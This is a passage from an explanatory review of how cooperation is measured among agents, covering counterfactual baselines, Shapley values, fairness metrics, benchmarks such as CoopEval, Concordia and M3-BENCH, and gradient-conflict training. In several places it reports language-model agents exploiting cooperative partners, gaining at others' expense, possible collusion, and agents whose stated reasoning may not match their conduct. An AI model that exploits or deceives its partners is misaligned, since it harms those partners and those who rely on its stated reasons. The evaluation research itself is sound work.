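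The two measures therefore capture different things that people call cooperation. Kosoy's coefficient measures how good B's conduct was for A, whatever B's reasons. The self-interest baseline subtracts the benefit A would have received if B had only followed its own incentives. The remainder is closer to evidence of B's disposition, though a selfish agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma by mistake also gets +3.

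Suppose a designer changes the rewards so that two selfish agents face a Stag Hunt instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they stop defecting and start to hunt together. Their coefficients rise from 0 to 1, which reflects a real improvement for both. Their difference from self-interest stays at 0 because they are as selfish as before. The coefficient is the useful figure for judging the new rewards, while the difference from self-interest is more informative about how the same agents would behave if the rewards changed again.

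Whenever B departs from its most selfish choice, it lowers its own payoff, unless the two choices tie. Ties aside, a positive difference therefore means that B helped while lowering its own payoff, and a negative one means that it did harm while lowering its own payoff, such as by foraging when hunting would have been better for both. Help and harm that benefit B both score zero, so a score of zero doesn't mean that B did no harm. In a common-payoff game, a team that plays perfectly scores zero throughout.

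This baseline is ambiguous when a selfish agent's best options are tied. In the earlier example, the gatekeeper can give the traveler 4 points without gaining or losing anything, so a selfish gatekeeper has no preference between opening and closing the gate. Opening it counts as +4 if we assume a selfish gatekeeper would keep it closed, 0 if it would open it, and +2 if it would toss a coin. Kosoy's coefficient for opening the gate is 1 in all three cases.

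The difference can also jump when the partner's behavior changes slightly. If A hunts 74 percent of the time, hunting earns B an expected 2.96 points and foraging earns 3, so hunting counts as a sacrifice that gives A an expected 2.96 extra points. If A hunts 76 percent of the time, hunting is B's selfish choice, so the difference is zero. A small error in estimating A's policy could therefore change whether B appears generous.

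### Partners who are easy to exploit

Comparing an agent with a purely selfish player makes moderate exploitation look kind when the partner lets itself be exploited. The extortioner in the previous section earned 3.73 points per round against an agent that always cooperated, which earned 1.91. A purely selfish player would have defected in every round and left that agent with nothing. Measured against that baseline, the extortioner gave its victim 1.91 points per round.

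The victim gets no credit for cooperating, because full cooperation earns the most against this extortioner, and a selfish player would also have cooperated every time. The comparison makes the extortioner look generous and the victim merely self-interested.

Kosoy's coefficient does better, because it correctly scores the victim above the extortioner. The victim could have given the extortioner a payoff anywhere from 1 to 3.73. It gives 3.73, the maximum, and scores 1. The extortioner could have given the victim anywhere from 0 to 3. It gives 1.91 and scores 0.64, which is too high for extortion.

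The extortioner does leave its victim better off than an unrestrained defector would, so the self-interest baseline is working correctly here. The problem is that holding the other agent's strategy fixed treats the victim's unconditional cooperation as a given that the extortioner is free to exploit. Testing the same agent against several partners, including some that punish defection, would show how much its apparent generosity depends on its partner.

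### If the agent had not been there

A third baseline is what would have happened without the agent. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg used it in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* to explain how people assign responsibility for help and hindrance. Participants watched a figure called red try to reach a star in limited time. Red could not move the boxes, but a second figure, blue, could move them into or out of red's way.

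In the first experiment, separate groups judged what blue intended, how likely red would have been to succeed if blue had not been there, how much effort blue made, and how responsible blue was for the outcome. The team then tried to predict the responsibility ratings from the other groups' average answers. Intention and the counterfactual judgment of red's success without blue together predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.93 across the scenarios, compared with 0.90 for intention alone and 0.68 for the counterfactual alone. The combination was also the best model for 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility.

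Individual scenarios show why both matter. In two of them, blue seemed equally keen to help and red reached the star, but red needed the help in only one. Participants held blue more responsible for red's success in that one. In a third, red succeeded although blue was trying to hinder it, and participants gave blue little credit.

In the second experiment, both figures were more sophisticated. Red tried to work out what blue intended, and blue could exploit this, for example by picking up a box as if to clear the way and then leaving it where it was. The combined model again fitted best overall (0.92), but this time the counterfactual alone (0.86) fitted slightly better than intention alone (0.83). The combined model was the best fit for only 14 of the 50 participants. People were also less sure what would have happened without blue, perhaps because red's route now depended on what it expected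 blue to do. The same kind of uncertainty will affect any baseline when the agents react to each other.

In the third experiment, red and blue met twice, and red failed the second time. Participants who saw both rounds, and so knew that red had evidence about blue, rated red's responsibility at 72.7 out of 100, compared with 44.0 among those who saw only the second. They rated blue's responsibility lower than the others did, at 49.9 compared with 59.5. People evidently consider what the recipient could have done differently. Kosoy's coefficient and the self-interest baseline leave this out because both hold A's strategy fixed while varying B's.

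These results support the view that people judge help partly by counterfactual comparison. They also suggest that a measure of outcomes alone will disagree with human judgment when an agent's intentions don't match the results. But they are weaker evidence about which baseline to use, because blue's only goal was to help or hinder red. A selfish blue would have had no reason to move, so making blue selfish would usually have had the same effect as removing it. The experiments also concern responsibility, which is not quite the same as how much help someone gave.

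Players of payoff-table games seem to think first of the other player's alternatives. *New paper on counterfactual thoughts about cooperation in social dilemmas* summarizes experiments by Stefania Pighin, Ruth Byrne and Katya Tentori with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. Participants who had played imagined that the outcome would have been different if the other player, rather than they themselves, had chosen differently. They were varying B's choice while holding A's fixed, as Kosoy's coefficient does, but the finding doesn't show which of B's choices makes a fair comparison.

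Removing a player is harder in a payoff table, because the table has no row for an absent player. Suppose A gets 4 points for hunting the stag with B. B's help is worth all 4 points if A would otherwise have hunted alone and got nothing, but only 1 point if A would have found nobody there and foraged for 3. Wu and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, since they let red find a new route in the version without blue.

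### Help that nobody sees and help that nobody needs

A baseline can reveal help that a record of actions doesn't show. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards give the example of a neighbor who leaves a parking spot open. The driver who takes it benefits without seeing the neighbor's choice. They study such "hidden gifts" in a grid world where each agent earns a reward for unlocking its own door, and all agents earn a larger reward if every door is unlocked.

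Counting helpful acts would miss the benefit of the open parking spot, since the neighbor did nothing. We can see the benefit by comparing what happened with a world in which the neighbor had parked there. The neighbor scores 1 on Kosoy's coefficient. Under the self-interest baseline, the neighbor gets credit only if they would have liked the spot, because a selfish neighbor without a car would also have left it empty.

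Comparisons that change one agent's action at a time can mislead when several agents could do the same job. Suppose two gatekeepers each open a gate, and the traveler needs only one open gate. If either gatekeeper had kept its gate closed, the traveler would still have got through, so neither gets credit for the traveler's 4 points. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* raises this problem for the vaccine makers AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna. Each may seem to have contributed nothing when judged separately, with the others' efforts taken as given, even though together they must have contributed something.

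If the traveler has to pass both gates, the gatekeepers get too much total credit instead of too little. The traveler would lose 4 points if either gate were closed, so each gatekeeper gets credit for 4, and the credits add up to 8.

The *Shapley value* avoids both results. It adds the agents one by one, credits each with the change it makes on arrival, and averages over all possible orders of arrival. If only one gate is needed, the first gatekeeper to arrive adds 4 and the other adds nothing. If both are needed, only the second adds 4. Each gatekeeper averages 2 in either case. Selmonaj and colleagues built their Intended Cooperation Value on Shapley values. Shapley values can take a lot of computation because the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of agents, so researchers usually have to sample the orders.

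Research on teams of people and AI agents uses a related measure, *constructive interdependence*, which is how much teammates rely on each other's actions to achieve a shared goal. Evaluations of these teams often report only the reward for completing the task. If the task is to cook a meal, a researcher could not tell from the reward whether the AI agent worked with its human partner or cooked the whole meal alone. Constructive interdependence is meant for teams with one goal, where relying on a partner is usually harmless. In a mixed-motive game, an extortioner's victim also relies on the extortioner, so a researcher would still need to know both players' payoffs.

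### The horizon and the model

The same behavior can produce different results depending on how many rounds ahead the comparison looks. Suppose A plays tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and B always cooperates. If the horizon is one round, a selfish B would defect, so cooperating gives A 3 points more than self-interest would. Over ten rounds, a selfish B would cooperate nine times to avoid retaliation and defect in the last round. A would then get 27 points instead of 30, a difference of only 0.3 per round. If there is no last round and the discount factor is 0.9, a selfish B would also always cooperate, so the difference is zero.

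Kosoy's coefficient also depends on the horizon. If A plays tit-for-tat and B defects in the first round, then cooperates in the second, B's coefficient for the first round alone is 0. Over both rounds, A gets 5 points, and B could have given it as few as 1 or as many as 6, so the coefficient is 0.8.

Barnett and colleagues leave the time horizon to the user, which is sensible because no single horizon suits every purpose. But two researchers can then report different amounts of cooperation for the same play. They can also disagree if they count effects over different areas. A farmer who diverts a stream to save a neighbor's field from flooding looks helpful if the comparison covers only the valley, but much less so if it includes the village downstream that loses its water. Researchers could at least show how much their results depend on the time horizon and the area by choosing both before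 seeing the results, then repeating the calculation with one or two alternatives.

All these baselines also require a researcher to work out what would have happened if B had acted differently. For Kosoy's coefficient, the researcher has to find the policies of B that are best and worst for A, and for the self-interest baseline, only the policy that is best for B. This takes seconds in a payoff table, but in a game as large as Diplomacy, the researcher can only find a good approximation through training or search.

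A poor approximation can distort the measure without anyone noticing. If the search finds that B could have given A at most 8 points when the true maximum is 10, and B actually gave 7, the coefficient will be too high. If B gave 9, the coefficient will exceed 1, which reveals the error. The self-interest baseline can be checked in a similar way, because the selfish policy must earn B at least as much as B's actual policy did. If it earns less, the search has failed and the baseline doesn't represent a competent selfish agent.

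The other agents' policies can also cause errors. To find the worst that B could do, a simulator has to predict how A would respond to betrayal, which A may never have encountered. A network trained on peaceful games may respond absurdly, and the baseline would then be wrong. Even the Intended Cooperation Value, which needs no payoffs, depends on the agents' policies being sensible in the situations it compares.

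When an agent acts for someone else, evaluators also have to decide whose interests should define the selfish baseline. If a shopping agent pays more than it had to, the seller does better than it would have with a hard bargainer, so the measure counts the overpayment as help, though the user who sent the agent would probably consider it a bad purchase.

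## Group payoff, its division, and the weight given to others

Measuring how well a whole group did needs no counterfactual baseline, because the researcher can simply add up what the agents received. The usual measure is the *collective return*, the total or average of the agents' payoffs over an episode:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Here N is the number of agents and rᵢ is the sum of agent i's rewards. Kim and Sycara use this average for mixed-motive games, and Du and colleagues describe the average reward as the goal of a team whose members have different rewards.

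### Total, equality and sustainability

The collective return puts the pairs that cooperate 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time in the right order, which the payoff correlation did not. But it requires a common unit for the agents' payoffs, and it ignores how the agents divide them. The *Gini coefficient* measures that division:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / ( 2N · Σᵢ rᵢ )

The Gini coefficient of the agents' payoffs is 0 when all agents receive the same payoff. If no payoff is negative, its maximum for N agents is 1 − 1/N, or 0.5 for two agents. Researchers often report equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient.

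Four pairs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma show how the two measures differ:

| Pair | Average payoffs | Collective return | Gini | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cooperates 90% of the time | 2.89, 2.89 | 2.89 | 0 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Extortioner and constant cooperator | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.82 | 0.16 | 2.67 | 1.91 |
| One always exploits the other | 5, 0 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
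| Both always defect | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Gini coefficient is the same for the best and worst pairs because both divide their payoffs equally. The collective return is almost as high for the extortioner and its victim as for the 90 percent cooperators. It is also higher when one agent completely exploits the other than when two agents each cooperate half the time and average 2.25.

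The last two columns combine the size of the payoffs with their division. Both are cases of *α-fairness*, which Kim and Sycara use to evaluate agents:

U = Σᵢ rᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α)

When α is 0, this is the total payoff. When α is 1, it becomes the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, which ranks outcomes in the same order as their geometric mean. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off agent counts. The choice of α can reverse a ranking. For example, complete exploitation ranks above mutual defection on total payoff but below it on the other two measures. The game itself does not determine which ranking is right.

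Equalizing payoffs can also lower their total. In Kim and Sycara's game Unfair Coins, a green agent and a red agent each earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its color. On average, 15 of every 16 coins are green. If each agent takes only its own color, the green agent earns 15 points for every 16 coins and the red agent earns 1. For the two to end up equal, the red agent has to take an average of 3.5 of the green coins, which leaves each agent with 4.5 points and lowers the total from 16 to 9.

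The experiments include a case where a high average return hid inequality and one where low inequality accompanied low returns. In Cleanup, agents trained on the collective return earned a high average return, but one agent took most of the apples while another mainly cleaned up waste (Gini coefficient 0.56). In Harvest, where apples regrow only if agents leave enough of them, agents trained to dislike inequality had the lowest Gini coefficient (0.09), but their returns were among the lowest.

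Negative payoffs make the Gini coefficient harder to interpret. Two selfish agents in Unfair Coins had a coefficient of 0.509, above the maximum of 0.5 for a pair without negative payoffs, so one of them must have had a negative payoff in at least some runs. If the payoffs add up to zero, the coefficient is undefined.

For games with a resource that can run out, researchers often report *sustainability* as well. This is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

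S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

where tᵢ is the average turn on which agent i received a positive reward. Suppose an episode of Harvest lasts 1,000 turns. Agents that strip the orchard in the first 100 turns score about 50, and agents that pick steadily to the end score about 500. But the measure ignores how much they pick. Agents that can't find an apple until turn 900 and then strip the orchard score about 950, so sustainability means little without the collective return beside it.

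### How current tests score language-model agents

Payoffs from different games need a common scale before a researcher can average them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use two reference outcomes:

score = (u − u_D) / (u_C − u_D)

Here u is the payoff a model received, u_D is what it would receive if everyone defected, and u_C is what it would receive if everyone chose the most cooperative action. Universal defection therefore scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1. Rescaling a game's payoffs doesn't change the score.

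The benchmark has four games, one of which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Public Goods Game, each of three players can give up 1 point to produce 1.5 points, which all three share equally. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, and repeated undercutting brings the price down to $2.

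Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in every combination, telling each to maximize its own points. They compared play in the plain games with play under four mechanisms that can make cooperation more rewarding. *Repetition* has the same players meet again. *Reputation* changes partners but lets players see each other's past actions. *Mediation* lets players have a third party choose for them according to a published plan. *Contracts* let players agree to pay each other for particular actions.

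The team also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more:

| Mechanism | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' own history | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with their past partners' history too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
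| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models nearly always defected. The differences between mechanisms are large. Yet Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of them can support full cooperation among selfish players in the same strong sense, except the simpler kind of reputation, for which they have a weaker result. They ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages over many combinations are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

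These averages describe groups. A single model's score within a group measures the payoff it received, not how much it cooperated. In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator scores 2, and the cooperator scores −1. GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the only one that cooperated often without a mechanism, and it had the lowest score, −0.13. The defectors scored between 0.09 and 0.14, partly by exploiting GPT-4o.

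Scores above 1 have a similar explanation. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.06 when it reasoned before answering and 1.14 when it didn't. No outcome in the four games has a higher total than full cooperation, and contracts only move points between players, so any excess above 1 came from other players' shares. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team describes as sometimes "overly nice" with contracts, averaged 0.56, though its results varied widely.

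A high group score is also poor evidence of goodwill. When another language model classified the reasons the models gave, the most common were maximizing their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. This is good news for someone designing a marketplace for agents, because the cooperation doesn't depend on goodwill. But the high score doesn't show how the same models would behave without the mechanism, and the first row of the table suggests they would defect.

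The group may also do well at the expense of people or agents outside it. Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms for cooperation could support collusion. In Communicate Out of Prison, for example, three suspects who all clear each other are sentenced to a total of 15 years. If two of them ally against the third instead, the pair's combined sentence falls from 10 years to 0, but the total for all three rises to 20. Whether the allies' conduct counts as cooperation depends on whose payoffs the researcher adds up.

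The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, instead used each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum scores as reference points, rescaling them to 0 and 1. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that 25 teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and that the average rescaled score was 0.43.

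This figure is not comparable with CoopEval's averages because they use different scales. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 5, mutual cooperation that gives each player 3 points scores 1 on CoopEval's scale but 0.6 on a scale from the lowest possible payoff to the highest. Mutual defection scores 0 on CoopEval's scale and 0.2 on the other.

The contest varied the mix of players in each group, which is its most useful feature for judging a single agent. In *resident* scenarios, copies of the agent made up most of the group, which tested whether they could sustain cooperation with each other. In *visitor* scenarios, the agent joined a group made up mostly of other players and had to adapt to them. Only five of the submitted agents did significantly better than a baseline the organizers call the rational agent. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial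 behavior were particularly hard.

The organizers ranked agents mainly by Elo rating, which compares players with one another, so a high rank means only that an agent beat the other entrants. Several participants reported much better scores in the practice scenarios than in the 14 held-out ones, so the low average may partly reflect overfitting to the practice scenarios.

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) score agents' stated reasoning and messages separately from their behavior, because an agent can cooperate for several rounds only to exploit its partner later. They tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games. In the hardest group of games, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale, a model built for long reasoning, averaged 78 out of 100 for behavior, 94 for reasoning and 58 for communication. People averaged 81, 78 and 85. The mismatch between the model's scores is a reason to look more closely,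 but it is weak evidence of the model's motive. Xie and colleagues caution that stated reasoning may not reflect what the model actually computed. Claude Opus 4.5, which judged the reasoning, was also one of the models tested, although they report that the main conclusions held when they changed the judge.

### The weight on another agent's payoff

A more direct way to describe an agent's disposition is to state how much it values the other agent's payoff. If the payoffs are X and Y, the first agent acts to maximize

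U = X + w · Y

A weight w of 0 means the agent is completely selfish, and a weight of 1 means it values a point for the other agent as much as a point for itself. A negative weight means it will give something up to harm the other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with a weight above 2/3 prefers cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting it. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so a weight above 1/4 is enough. If both agents have the same weight, the correlation between their weighted payoffs, with all four cells equally likely, rises with it:

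| Weight | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Correlation of weighted payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defect | Defect | −0.69 |
| 1/4 | Defect | Either | −0.33 |
| 1/2 | Defect | Cooperate | 0.24 |
| 2/3 | Either | Cooperate | 0.64 |
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 |

With a weight of 1/2, the correlation is already positive, but each agent would still exploit a cooperator. A positive correlation therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, even when it accounts for the agents' concern for each other.

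Zizzo calls the step from X to X + wY a *harmony transformation*. He proves that the outcome with the highest total payoff still has the highest total after the transformation, and that it becomes a Nash equilibrium if the weight is large enough. The required weight is the amount a player would gain by deviating from that outcome, divided by the amount the other player would lose. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is (5 − 3) / (3 − 0), or 2/3. An agent that can give up 1 point so that another agent gains 3 needs a weight of only 1/3.

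The proof doesn't rule out worse equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, the pair earns 3 points in total if one agent hunts and the other forages, and 6 if both forage, so even an agent with a weight of 1 will forage if it expects the other to forage. But an agent that gives more weight to the other's payoff needs less confidence that the other will hunt before hunting is worthwhile. The required probability is 3 / (4 + 4w), where w is the weight, so it falls from 75 percent for a selfish agent to 37.5 percent when w is 1.

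The same formula can also represent something other than concern. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, present 20 environments for agents that both cooperate and compete. An *interdependence matrix* contains a weight Dᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for each ordered pair of agents, and agent i's utility is

Uᵢ = πᵢ + Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ · πⱼ

where πᵢ is its own payoff and the sum runs over the other agents. Pant and Yu say that these weights represent how much agents depend on each other, and are not an assumption about their preferences. They estimated some of the weights from historical records. In their model of a joint venture that made LCD screens, Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff because it relied heavily on Samsung's factories, while Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's.

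When two agents give each other unequal weight, the one that gives more can be exploited. If two agents with these weights played the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the one with 0.86 would cooperate whatever the other did. The one with 0.64, just below the threshold of 2/3, would defect and receive 5 points, leaving the other with 0.

Coopetition-Gym lets users train each agent on its own payoffs, the weighted sum or the group average, without changing the payoffs the environment generates. This separation is worth copying in any study of payoff correlation, because a correlation between weighted rewards partly measures the weights the designer chose. Researchers should compute the correlation from the unweighted payoffs or report both the weighted and unweighted correlations.

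### Why conduct rarely reveals the weight

Psychologists call the weight that people give to others *social value orientation*. They usually measure it by having people divide money between themselves and a stranger who can't respond, so that there is no selfish reason to be generous. They can express the result as an angle whose tangent is w, so that 0 degrees is selfish, 45 degrees gives both people equal weight, and the threshold of 2/3 is about 34 degrees.

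In ordinary play, agents can still have selfish reasons to cooperate. An agent that expects to meet a tit-for-tat player many times will cooperate even if it gives the other player's payoff a weight of 0. In CoopEval, the models nearly always cooperated under some mechanisms once users had switched to the models that earned more. A researcher who saw only those games could mistake this cooperation for great concern for others.

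Even in a one-shot game, a choice gives only a range for the weight a player puts on the other player's payoff. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, so consistent defection shows that the weight is below 1/2, but not that it is 0. The range applies only to the prompt used, and these models had instructions to maximize their own points.

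Occasional mistakes make the weight harder still to estimate. A common model of imperfect choice gives the probability of cooperating as 1 / (1 + e^(−kΔ)), where Δ is the advantage of cooperating in weighted payoff and k is how reliably the agent picks the better action. Consider two agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Agent | Cooperates with a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|
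| Selfish and careless (w = 0, k = 0.5) | 27% | 38% |
| Concerned and careful (w = 0.5, k = 2) | 27% | 88% |

A researcher who watched them play only against cooperators could not tell them apart. Their behavior toward defectors separates them easily.

A single weight may also misdescribe how an agent values others' rewards. Some agents care about inequality, and Kim and Sycara include a version that subtracts a share of any gap between an agent's reward and the others'. If an agent subtracts half the gap, whichever side is ahead, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so it cooperates. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0 − 2.5 = −2.5, less than the 1 from mutual defection, so it defects. An agent with a constant weight of 1/2 does the reverse in both cases.

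To estimate the weight an agent gives to another agent's payoff, a researcher can offer it a series of anonymous, one-time choices to give the other agent 3 points by giving up some of its own. If it gives up 1 point but refuses to give up 2, its weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. Repeating the series with the recipient sometimes ahead and sometimes behind would show whether the weight is constant. These estimates assume that both agents' payoffs are measured in the same unit. If the recipient's designer multiplies its rewards by ten, the same choices imply a weight one tenth as large.

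### Conflict in agents that are still learning

An agent with a weight of 1 on everyone else's payoff would try to maximize the collective return. Kim and Sycara's test for conflict in effect compares such an agent with a completely selfish one, by checking whether the gradients of agent i's own return and of the collective return have a negative inner product:

∇Rᵢ · ∇R < 0

The inner product is the sum of the component-by-component products of the two gradients. Suppose a policy has two parameters, with an own gradient of (2, 1) and a collective gradient of (−1, 1). The inner product is −2 + 1 = −1, so the two gradients conflict. The test applies to the current policy, so a shared trend over training can't create a false result, as it can with a correlation.

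Kim and Sycara use the test in a training method, FCGrad. When the two gradients don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted mixture of them. When they do, the method favors whichever return is lower, the agent's own or the average. An agent that earns less than the average follows its own gradient after removing the part that opposes the collective one. In the example, this gives (2, 1) + ½ · (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5), which raises the agent's own return and, for a very small step, leaves the collective return unchanged. An agent that earns more than the average follows the collective gradient after removing the part that opposes its own.

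They trained agents in Unfair Coins and in versions of Cleanup and Harvest where some agents start closer to the apples. The Gini coefficients were:

| Training method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return only | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Collective return only | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Aversion to inequality | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Mixture without conflict handling | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
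| FCGrad | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

FCGrad's average return in Cleanup was also comparable to that of agents trained on the collective return alone, and in Harvest it had the highest average, geometric mean and minimum return. The method in the fourth row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same mixture but ignores conflicts. Most of the gain in equality in Unfair Coins and Cleanup comes from mixing the two gradients, and handling conflicts adds less. The results are averages over four training runs, and the team chose a different mixture for each game.

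These experiments support using gradient conflict as a training signal more strongly than they support using it as a measure of how agents treat each other. Kim and Sycara prove that each agent's return approaches the group average, but their proof assumes that conflicts keep recurring, which they acknowledge may not happen in practice. The projection can also stop an agent from learning. If the agent's only parameter is its probability of cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the two gradients always conflict, and removing the opposing part leaves a gradient of zero, so the parameter never changes.

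With more than one parameter, the result depends on how the programmer writes the policy. If the second parameter in the earlier example uses a unit twice as large, the gradients become (2, 2) and (−1, 2). Their inner product is −2 + 4 = 2, so the conflict disappears even though the agent and the game are the same. Noise can also easily change the sign of an inner product near zero, because researchers estimate gradients from a limited number of episodes. Reporting the angle between the gradients, and how much it varies between batches of episodes, would help readers judge whether a conflict is real.

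Agents can also learn a worse outcome when the test finds no conflict. In the Stag Hunt, suppose each agent hunts only 10 percent of the time. An agent that hunted more often would usually hunt alone, which would lower both its own expected payoff and the pair's average. The two gradients therefore agree, and both agents learn to forage for 3 points each, although hunting together would give them 4. The gradients conflict only when the partner hunts between 37.5 and 75 percent of the time. Hunting becomes the better choice above 37.5 percent for an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 1, and above 75 percent for a selfish agent.
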